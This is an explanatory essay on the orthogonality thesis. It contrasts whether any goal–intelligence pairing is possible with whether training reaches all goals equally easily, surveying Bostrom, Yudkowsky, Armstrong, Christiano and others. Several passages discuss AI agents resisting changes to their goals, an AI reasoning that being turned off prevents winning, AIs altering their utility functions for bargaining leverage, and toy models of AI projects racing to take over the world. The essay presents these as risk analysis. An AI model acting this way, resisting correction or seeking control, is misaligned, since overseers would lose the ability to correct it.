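# The orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and as a claim about what training can reach

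## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what are its two readings?

The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what goals it could have. A brilliant machine could devote all of its intelligence to something that every human being would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He was arguing against the assumption that a mind far beyond the human level would have the traits people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence or humility.

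The thesis has since become a standard part of the argument that advanced AI endangers humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They dispute the argument as a whole but accept the second premise for the kind of intelligence Bostrom has in mind.

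Bostrom wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal axes are at right angles. Intelligence runs along one and final goals along the other, and each point stands for a "logically possible" agent with that pairing. Müller and Cannon give the example of chess computers of different strengths, which would lie along a single line because they all have the same goal and differ only in intelligence. They also remark that the picture is loose, because neither goals nor intelligence plausibly come in one dimension. The phrase "more or less" leaves room for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

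Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which implies nothing about the worth of the ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man carefully plans his life to avoid pain but is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational, but the thesis requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner. Someone who takes "intelligence" to include an ability to see which goals are worth having may reject the sentence quoted above without disagreeing with what Bostrom meant by it.

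A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with paperclips in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum. If aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would become very good at making paperclips, but they would do it for the money. The thesis is about an agent that would do the same work unpaid. The stock example in the literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It might well study metallurgy and buy factories, but only as means to that goal.

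### Possible agents and trainable agents

Bostrom distinguished whether such an agent is possible from how hard it would be to build. In his fourth footnote he wrote that under the thesis nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to construct the intelligence. He also thought an AI that only counts the grains of sand on a beach, computes digits of pi or makes paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

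The phrase "can freely vary" nonetheless allows more than one interpretation, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström noted in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The two interpretations that matter for evidence from machine learning are these:

- **The possibility reading:** for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal, an agent with that pairing could exist.
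- **The accessibility reading:** training procedures reach every pairing of goal and competence equally easily.

A training procedure here consists of the learning algorithm, the network and its starting weights, the environment, the settings and the budget. Competence is an agent's score on a stated goal, on a scale from random behaviour to the best known behaviour.

The paperclip maximiser shows how the possibility reading can be true while the accessibility reading is false. Suppose a program could exist that predicts very accurately how many paperclips each plan would yield and carries out the best plan. The possibility reading requires only that such a program could exist, even if it is enormous and nobody ever finds it. Now suppose that every training procedure anyone tries needs a thousand times as much experience to produce a competent paperclip maker as to produce an equally competent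 chess player. The accessibility reading would then be false, but the program would still be possible.

Yudkowsky explicitly means the first reading. He says the thesis asserts that "there exists at least one possible agent" for a given goal, somewhere in the space of possible designs, and he denies that it covers every architecture or every way of constructing agents. His example of a design that suits some goals badly is AIXI-tl, a formal model of an idealised agent. Its goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it into an agent whose goal is to make large diamonds in the world. He does not count this against the thesis, because some other design might be able to pursue that goal.

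Neither reading is a claim about which goals future machines will probably have. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, separates the theoretical possibility of unfriendly AI from its likelihood, and both from the much stronger idea that intelligence and motivation are statistically independent. Likelihood depends partly on what developers want, so goals that are equally easy to train would not necessarily be equally common. According to the post, if human-friendly goals were about as easy to build in as any others, most AI systems might end up friendly because most developers would aim for that.

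Readers confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll asking forum readers what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 picked options that describe theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment may have influenced the second poll, so the results can't show how common each interpretation was, but they suggest that both were in circulation.

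The dispute continues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence and values, an assumption it identifies with the orthogonality thesis. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This argument concerns how one process, evolution, produced intelligence. It might be a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values separate easily in practice, but it is a weak reason to doubt that an agent with strange values *could* exist. The paper itself words the thesis as a claim about what is possible "in theory".

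### How reinforcement learning sets a goal

The accessibility reading depends on what training does. The branch of machine learning closest to the thesis is reinforcement learning. In the chapter *Introduction* of their textbook on the subject (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward, where the learner has to find out which actions to take by trying them. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent's absolute control, which for a robot usually includes its own motors. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and acts, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward.

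A programmer sets the task by writing the reward function, the rule that assigns this number to what happens. Sutton and Barto give several examples in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot learning to walk receives a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze loses a point for every time step until it gets out. A robot that collects empty cans might receive +1 per can, and a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto advise programmers to reward only the result they want, because a chess program that also earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

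The goal of training is to increase the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one trip through the maze. An agent that spends 20 steps in the maze has a return of −20 and does better than one that spends 50. Programmers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ⋯. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after R₁ adds only about 0.35.

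The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In a small maze, the policy can be a table with one entry per square. A robot with a camera would need an entry for every possible image, which is far too many to store, so researchers use a neural network instead. This is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine which action follows each observation. Reinforcement learning with such networks is called deep reinforcement learning. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) lists two of its practical difficulties, getting the agent to explore its environment effectively and keeping the network's learning stable.

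During training, the agent acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with good results more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this as a search through the space of policies for one that maximises expected reward. The search uses experience and computing time, and both are limited, so it ends with the best policy it found, which may be far worse than the best possible one. Some rewards also guide the search much better than others. The walking robot gets useful feedback from every step, while a robot rewarded only for opening a safe with a ten-digit code learns almost nothing from its first million failures.

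### Why arbitrary rewards look like a test

In this setup, a programmer can change the reward function and leave everything else alone. If the walking robot is rewarded for moving backwards, or for holding one foot in the air, the same algorithm still runs on the same network in the same environment. There is good evidence that one algorithm can work for many tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) tested an algorithm called DreamerV3 with a single fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Atari games and Minecraft, and reports that it outperformed specialised methods. But the environments changed along with the rewards, and people had picked those tasks because they seemed worth solving, so the results don't show how well the algorithm would do on pointless goals.

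The goal has to be swapped before training. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* explains that many reinforcement learning agents have no separate component that holds the goal. They learn a policy directly from the reward, and a policy that is optimal for one reward function may do very badly under another. A new goal then requires more training. The accessibility reading concerns how much more, and how to measure that is a separate problem.

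In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) come close to stating the thesis in reinforcement learning terms. They hypothesise that intelligence arises in the service of maximising reward, and that in a rich environment the choice of reward may matter little. A squirrel would need to perceive, move about and handle objects whether it maximised its food, its survival time or its number of offspring. They write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal that it is ...". This is a conjecture about many rewards and many environments, which they support with examples but without measuring how much training each reward would take.

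One could try to test the thesis by training agents on many reward functions, drawn at random or picked without regard to usefulness, and measuring how competent each agent becomes. The reward function stands in for the final goal and the score for intelligence, so each run seems to give a point on Bostrom's graph. If the agents became competent on one reward after another, that would look like support for the thesis, while a reward on which every run failed would look like a gap in the graph.

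Both substitutions are open to doubt. A high score on one task shows competence at that task, which may involve little of the general skill at prediction and planning that the thesis is about. And the quantity that a programmer rewards need not become what the agent pursues for its own sake. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that seek reward itself. An agent could also learn to pursue, competently, something else that happened to accompany the reward during training.

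Even if the substitutions were harmless, it would be unclear what a result showed. If training on some odd reward fails, the goal may be hard for any agent to achieve, as opening the safe would be for a human burglar without the code. Or the training recipe may suit that goal badly, while another would work easily. Or an agent with that goal may be impossible. Only the last explanation would count against the possibility reading, and the failed run could look the same in all three cases. So anyone citing trained agents for or against the orthogonality thesis first needs to settle which of its two readings the experiment tests, if either.

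## What does it take for every pairing of intelligence and goal to be possible?

Under the possibility reading, the orthogonality thesis requires only that at least one agent be possible for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal. This is hard to refute, because someone would have to name a large class of goals and show that no highly intelligent agent of any design could have them.

The thesis needs an argument only for high levels of intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, defending it in *General purpose intelligence*, points out that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so if a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, a less intelligent one is too.

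An agent can be possible in several senses. It is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature and the available matter allow it to exist. A program that compares 10¹⁰⁰ plans before every move may be logically possible, but no computer in this universe could run it. A stricter standard requires that the agent could reach its level of intelligence with about as much computing power as any other equally intelligent agent.

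Bostrom argues that pairings of intelligence and goal are logically possible because an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Armstrong starts from logical possibility, then argues that such agents could exist in our universe and that people who could build AI at all could build it with a very wide range of goals. He says his arguments make this last claim more likely but do not prove it. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a statement about the "logical design space" of agents, but he also defends a version in which an agent with a strange goal is no less efficient than one with an ordinary goal.

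### The weak form and the strong form

Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis is about tractable goals. A goal is tractable if someone with a reason to pursue it could work out how without an absurd amount of computation. Making paperclips is tractable, since people could do it if aliens paid them to, so the weak form implies that some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them.

The strong form is the further claim that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or peculiar. Let U be a function that gives each outcome a score, such as the number of paperclips in existence. An agent that wants a high U for its own sake can achieve it at least as well as a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, could for pay. Like someone paid to make paperclips, the agent would remember to harvest food, and it would do scientific research if that led to more paperclips.

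Yudkowsky also explains that the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because a mental defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect also made it worse at reasoning. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the defect, so it would outperform the agent that wanted them.

The comparison with paid workers separates the difficulty of a task from any difficulty in wanting it done. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making the SHA512 hash of a digitised quantum state of the universe equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits. The only known way to find data that produces a chosen string is to try one input after another, with about 1 chance in 2⁵¹² each time. People wouldn't know how to achieve this goal however much money the aliens offered.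 An agent with the goal would fail too, but that wouldn't count against the strong form because the paid workers would do no better.

Yudkowsky excuses only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve U in the outside world. If, for every goal U except being nice to all sapient life, agents had special trouble making sure they kept pursuing U or designing successors that would pursue it, he would accept that the facts contradicted the thesis. The strong form is therefore falsifiable, which is a point in its favour.

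The strong form is also easy to mistake for the claim about what training can reach. In an earlier wording, still in the page's edit history on LessWrong, the claim was that there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent with a given goal. The current wording replaces "creating" with "the existence of", and the difficulty it rules out is in the agent's "necessary internal cognition". The strong form is therefore about the thinking a finished agent has to do, and it could be true even if some goals took far longer to train than others. Yudkowsky's views on which goals developers could feasibly give an AI are a separate matter.

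### A planner that accepts any goal

The most convincing argument for the possibility reading is to describe an agent and show that its goal is interchangeable. Consider a planner that does the following whenever it has to act:

1. It goes through every policy π open to it and calculates the probability P(o | π) of each outcome o.
2. It scores each outcome with a utility function U and works out the expected score of each policy, which is the sum of P(o | π) × U(o) over all outcomes.
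3. It carries out the policy with the highest expected score.

Suppose plan A yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.5 and otherwise none, while plan B yields 40 for certain. If U is the number of paperclips, plan A scores 50 and plan B scores 40, so the planner chooses A. If U is instead 1 when there is at least one paperclip and 0 when there are none, plan A scores 0.5 and plan B scores 1, so the planner chooses B. The planner's predictions and its method of comparing plans are the same in both cases, since U is used only to score the predicted outcomes.

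U has to be computable, meaning that some procedure can score any outcome in finite time. If there are finitely many policies and outcomes, the planner always finishes and picks a policy with the highest expected score on its list. Such a planner exists for every computable U. The claim that all sufficiently intelligent minds must come to value human welfare can't be true of these planners, because most of them have a U that gives human welfare no weight.

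Yudkowsky connects this with David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact. An agent can answer it very well without any opinion on whether paperclips are worth having, and the planner needs only factual answers like this.

Armstrong makes the same argument with AIXI, the idealised agent that AIXI-tl is a computable variant of. AIXI maximises a reward signal and, up to a finite constant, does so more successfully than any other agent. Armstrong supposes that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* calls the thesis "trivially true" in this extreme theoretical case, and the final paper drops the "trivially". The caution seems right, because an AIXI that found a way to send itself the signal without making any paperclips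 would have no reason to make them. The planner above avoids this problem if it predicts paperclips in the world and not just its own inputs.

### Where the construction stops

The planner is only logically possible, because it compares every possible sequence of actions. With ten actions to choose from at each step and a hundred steps to plan, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real agent would need shortcuts, and the construction doesn't guarantee that good ones exist for every goal.

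Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to get from the impossible planner to a physically possible agent. He supposes that a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal G is asked to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. The super-agent would be intelligent enough to find the most effective design. He argues that it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the AI it designs could still exist.

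The super-agent would find the best design there is, but if every realistic agent with goal G were mediocre, the best one would be mediocre too. The thought experiment does make clear how much a sceptic has to claim. Armstrong lists seven things that someone who denies the thesis must assert about some goal G, and all of them follow from the first, that no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal. The sceptic must also say that no human society could design such an algorithm, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. If one treats a society as the algorithm, the sceptic must even say that a rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve G itself. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, and for goals like making paperclips he is surely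 right.

He has a more practical argument based on what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If somebody could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask it what various actions would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Any superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its actions, so a sceptic would need to explain why only agents with certain goals could have this ability. However, the combined system can choose only among actions that the human-level AI thinks to ask about, so it might do much worse than a superintelligence that devised its own plans.

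The construction also leaves out agents that can modify themselves, since the simplest formulas for planners, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, describe agents without that option. An agent able to examine and alter its own goals might still always drift towards some particular goal. Yudkowsky answers with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become an agent that cares about something else, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

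One reader of Yudkowsky's page objected that this shows only that agents will *try* to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Research on "tiling agents", which can approve successors that share their goals, addresses part of the objection. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 this work had produced specifications of agents that reason about themselves, keep their goals stable and allow a free choice of utility function. But their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered (2 to the power 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10), so they are no more buildable than the simple planner. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must believe that researchers can make such algorithms efficient for protecting sapient life but not for making paperclips, and he knows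 of no reason to believe that.

### Christiano's objection about efficiency

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought there might be such reasons. In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, he expressed surprise that people were 99% confident in the thesis and asked what "arbitrarily powerful" meant. If it covers a dumb search with unlimited computing power, the thesis is much easier to accept. If it requires agents with any goal to be as efficient as the best agents, he thought 99% confidence "seems clearly crazy". He added that only the second interpretation makes sense if "can exist" means physically possible, because physical agents probably have limited resources.

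Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced technologically. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. Even if the standard were 50% efficiency, he would say only that the thesis was "very likely" true. He added that the thesis has to hold for every goal, and that it seemed to him much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

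He suggested several ways in which it might fail:

- **Internal competition.** A powerful agent may contain many processes, and it may have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its overall goal. An agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might get away with less of this work.
- **Goals about the outside world.** Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise an agent's sensory input. Redirecting them towards anything else might take a fixed share of the agent's resources.
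- **Complicated goals.** An agent's goal may have to shape its behaviour at a fairly detailed level. If so, agents with complicated goals would have at least slightly more work to do than agents with simple ones.

These are speculations, as Christiano acknowledged. More generally, he argued that nobody understood the matter well enough to be so confident. He wrote that the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, from which we can learn nothing about efficiency. That seems a fair assessment of the planner.

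Yudkowsky replied that he had not given the 99% lightly and suspected that they were talking about different things. He asked whether Christiano would agree that an agent with human values and 95% efficiency would have no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies, and little disadvantage even if AI advanced slowly. Christiano answered that a 5% gap would be "regrettable but far from catastrophic". In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. If each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

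So the two disagreed more about how small the gap must be for the thesis to count as true than about its likely size. The weak form is consistent with all of Christiano's suggestions. If the strong form is taken to require equal efficiency for every goal, it does not follow from any argument Yudkowsky or Armstrong gives.

### The admitted exceptions

Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He and its other defenders accept that some goals cannot be paired with every level of intelligence, or fall outside the thesis.

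| Goal | Why it is a problem | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|
| To be stupid, or much less efficient | An intelligent agent with this goal would not stay intelligent for long | Bostrom, Armstrong |
| To impress people who want the agent to be less efficient | The goal refers indirectly to the agent's own intelligence | Armstrong |
| A very complex goal in a very simple mind | The mind lacks the memory to store the goal, or the processing power to act on it | Bostrom |
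| A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check | The agent could not function on any reasonable scale | Armstrong |
| To make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips | The goal prescribes how the agent thinks, not just what it brings about | Yudkowsky |

Armstrong's restricted thesis is that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

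The possibility reading holds even for contradictory goals, because an agent can have a goal that it cannot achieve. Yudkowsky gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong mentions the goal of disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer B from "A" and "if A then B") within classical logic. An intelligent agent would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

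Given all these exclusions, one might suspect that defenders will throw out any goal that causes trouble. The reader who questioned the Gandhi argument made the same complaint, using the example of circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders had told the reader that such preferences don't count as goals. But if "goals" just means whatever intelligent agents can have, the thesis is true by definition and we learn nothing from it.

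A less arbitrary boundary would include only the goals that the planner covers, which are those a computable utility function can express. This excludes circular preferences, because U(A) would have to be greater than U(B), U(B) greater than U(C), and U(C) greater than U(A). Defenders of the construction can state this condition in advance. It still allows goals about paperclips, grains of sand and digits of pi, which are the ones that people who find the thesis incredible usually have in mind.

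### Goals that depend on the environment

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to be stupid shows that a pairing can exist without lasting. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that much more ordinary goals could be unstable when an agent has to deal with other powerful agents. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what human minds can do.

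The preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* includes a simple bargaining game in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one agent can see that the other's utility function makes any share below $80 unbearable, it will probably let the other have the $80. A paperclip maximiser that needs money for wire might therefore benefit from giving itself such a utility function, although if both agents did this, they would both get nothing.

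In these situations, the other agents can at least partly observe the AGI's utility function and are responding to it, so the AGI would have to actually change its goal, not just behave as if it had. A smarter AGI will usually understand such situations better, so its intelligence would influence which goals it ends up with.

How much an AGI would change its goal depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent has no need to change its goal, while one with a few other powerful agents around it will probably make some modifications. In the most extreme case, many evenly matched AGIs compete for scarce resources, can't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Miller and colleagues argue that each AGI might then give up almost all of its original goal for one that favourably influences the others, and that the survivors might converge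 on nearly the same utility function.

Miller and colleagues define a strong and a weak orthogonality thesis, though they use these labels differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that more or less every pairing of intelligence and final goal is compatible in *any* environment. Their weak thesis is that more or less every pairing is compatible in *some* environment, which may differ from one pairing to another. They offer their examples as counterexamples only to the strong thesis. The possibility reading requires only the weak one, since an agent that could exist in just some environments is still a possible agent. But the counterexamples matter for predicting what goals a population of competing AIs would have after a long time.

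### Moral knowledge and the meaning of "intelligence"

The oldest objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. This requires a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgements are tied to motivation. Many philosophers hold only a weaker form, which is compatible with the thesis: people who call an act right are, as part of what they mean, expressing some motivation to do it. The strong form, which Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism", is that knowing what is right would motivate any being that had this knowledge. If that were true, a paperclip maximiser that came to fully understand morality could not remain one.

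Bostrom has two replies that grant much of this. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its moral beliefs supply. Or it might be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser might predict everything people will say about right and wrong with extreme accuracy. An internalist can insist that it doesn't *truly* understand right and wrong, but this lack of understanding would not make it any worse at getting what it wants.

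Müller and Cannon raise the objection differently. They accept the thesis only for Bostrom's kind of intelligence, which they call instrumental. They argue that a superintelligence that threatened humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", yet they seem to assume that it will never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to expect the first thought but rule out the second.

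Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" thoughts could mean thoughts the machine can consider or thoughts it can come to accept as true. A superintelligence could consider any moral claim that people can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means better by the machine's own goal, then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. If such a machine considers changing its goal, it will judge the change by its current goal and usually decide against it.

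Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. He also says it would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who learned them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, though he does not rule it out.

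The planner helps with the circularity because it can calculate how any moral theory would rank its options and still choose by U. An agent with a fixed goal is therefore possible, at least when it has unlimited computing power and cannot rewrite itself. Häggström's worry may still apply to agents that have realistic limits and can change their own goals. For them he also considers an intermediate possibility, credited to Armstrong, that goals drift over time and settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Designers could then choose among the stable points by choosing where the AI starts, but could not make it keep whatever goal they liked.

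## Who claims that training reaches all goals equally easily, and what depends on it?

None of the best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis claims that training reaches every goal equally easily. Bostrom thought a paperclip-making AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values. According to a note on Yudkowsky's page, some goals "might be much harder to build and test than others" in practice. Silver and colleagues come closest to endorsing the claim with their conjecture that the choice of reward may matter little in a rich environment, but they don't discuss how much training each reward would require. The accessibility reading is mostly an assumption that critics accuse defenders of making.

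The accusation is hard to assess because people use the word "orthogonality" for at least four different claims about building AI:

- **The some-procedure claim:** for nearly every pairing of goal and competence, there is some feasible training procedure that reaches it.
- **The one-procedure claim:** there is a single feasible procedure that reaches nearly every pairing when developers change only the goal.
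- **The equal-cost claim:** a single procedure reaches a given level of competence for the same amount of experience or computation, whatever the goal. This is the accessibility reading, stated for one procedure.
- **The independence claim:** among the AI systems that people actually build, a system's competence tells us nothing about its goals.

Suppose walking robots and chess programs can each be trained, but no single recipe can train both. The some-procedure claim, that every goal can be reached by some recipe, could still be true. If somebody found a recipe that trained both, but one took far more effort than the other, the claim that training reaches all goals equally easily would still be false.

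The independence claim also depends on which goals developers choose. If they made nearly all of the most competent systems helpful assistants, the claim would be false even if training could reach every goal equally easily.

### Do abilities and goals develop separately?

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported work on AI safety but thought that people had scrutinised its founding arguments too little. He explained this view in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview on the institute's website. One idea he examined was the "process orthogonality thesis", his name for the claim that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes.

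For Garfinkel, a system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. He points out that agents develop through a series of changes, such as edits to a program, updates to a policy or genetic mutations. If the process orthogonality thesis were true, we could sort these changes fairly cleanly into those that affect what the agent can do and those that affect what it is trying to do. He thinks many changes affect both.

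Garfinkel's counterexamples are a thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue, the human brain and OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. The thermostat, the simplest of these, turns the heating on when the room is cold, and this one mechanism gives it both its ability to control the temperature and its "goal" of doing so. With OpenAI Five, the same updates that made the system better at the game also made it behave more like something that was trying to win. Garfinkel similarly doubts that anyone could divide human genes into "capability genes" and "goal genes".

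One reader objected that Deep Blue seems to support the thesis, because most of the progress behind it came from general advances in computing and its designers could add the rule for evaluating chess positions afterwards. The reader also mentioned DeepMind's success in applying general learning algorithms to many Atari games. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought someone might be able to put a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code and get a machine that tries to lose, although it would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning. He also agreed that better hardware helps people build systems with all sorts of goals. But he said that when developers train a new reinforcement learning agent, its goals and capabilities still develop together.

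Both of them could be right, because the reader is talking about methods that developers can reuse and Garfinkel is talking about what happens within a single training run. A developer could train a thousand agents from scratch with the same recipe, each on a different reward, and find that each needs a million episodes to become competent. Abilities and goals would develop together in every run, as Garfinkel says, but every goal would take the same amount of training. His counterexamples don't refute the accessibility reading, but they do undermine the picture of developers who first build an enormously capable machine and only then have to decide what goal to give it. Garfinkel says that his way of thinking about goals probably contributes to his relative optimism about aligning AI.

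Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* makes another distinction, between orthogonality in design, where people can build an AGI for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime, where a finished AGI can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. The simple planner described earlier can switch goals at runtime, but most agents trained by reinforcement learning can't.

Millidge argues that this flexibility makes an agent less efficient. A fully flexible agent has to work out its plans afresh, whereas a specialist can rely on responses it learned during training. The flexible agent also has to forgo shortcuts that work for only one task, and to learn and store information that is useless for its current goal in case a later goal needs it. For example, a chess program that might later have to make paperclips would need to know about steel. Millidge therefore expects designers to trade flexibility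 against efficiency. He thinks that how much efficiency they must give up for flexibility will influence whether the future contains a few general AIs or a very large number of specialised ones.

Readers of the post objected that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. One reader thought orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis and that Millidge should not have left it to a footnote. Millidge accepted the point, moved the footnote into the main text and suggested "well factoredness" as a name for his own topic. The correction matters because developers could train a separate specialist for each goal with equal effort, even if no specialist could ever switch to another goal.

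### What could people feasibly build?

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* proposes picking a goal and asking whether it is "realistically achievable to create a general intelligence that has this goal", rather than asking what goals an idealised AGI would have. This is a version of the some-procedure claim, with general intelligence in place of competence at one task. According to the post, the evidence so far suggests the answer is "no". Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines have no model of anything outside the board. Language prediction has generalised further than most other training objectives, but language models are much better at some things than at others. The post suggests that narrow training goals may provide too little information to produce general intelligence, at least without a gigantic amount of computing power.

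Each failure is usually weak evidence, even by the post's own account, partly because the systems differ in their environments as well as their goals. A chess engine's environment is a 64-square board, so it would have nothing else to learn about however ambitious its goal was. On Silver and colleagues' view, a simple goal might be enough in a complex environment. Chess engines have never had a complex environment, so we can't use them to settle which view is right.

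In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence separated from values would be useless in practice. He bases this on the frame problem, which is that an agent cannot examine every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. The simple planner was impossible to build for the same reason. An intelligent agent therefore has to filter out what it can ignore, and Heylighen thinks it uses values to do this.

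Heylighen argues that large language models get their filter from human writing, from which they absorb values along with facts. If someone asks a language model to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. If a company instead forced an AI to judge everything by the number of paperclips, the AI would lose its filter and have too many possibilities to consider. It could never finish listing the potential obstacles, which would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

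Heylighen is right that a real agent needs a filter, but he hasn't shown that the filter must contain human values. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, and they choose which to examine by what helps them win. Heylighen would reply that such shortcuts are specific to one sort of problem and may not generalise to the open world. That makes it reasonable to doubt whether anyone could build a competent paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't prove that nobody could. His argument better supports a more modest conclusion, that training on human writing makes human-like values easier to reach than alien ones. If so, the claim that training reaches all goals equally easily is false for that kind of training.

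Yudkowsky agrees that the thesis itself doesn't settle what people can build, since he denies that it covers every way of constructing agents. He defines three further claims about the methods that human beings could feasibly use:

- **Implementation dependence:** these methods are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't.
- **Value loadability:** at least one of these methods allows a free choice of the utility function that goes into an advanced agent.
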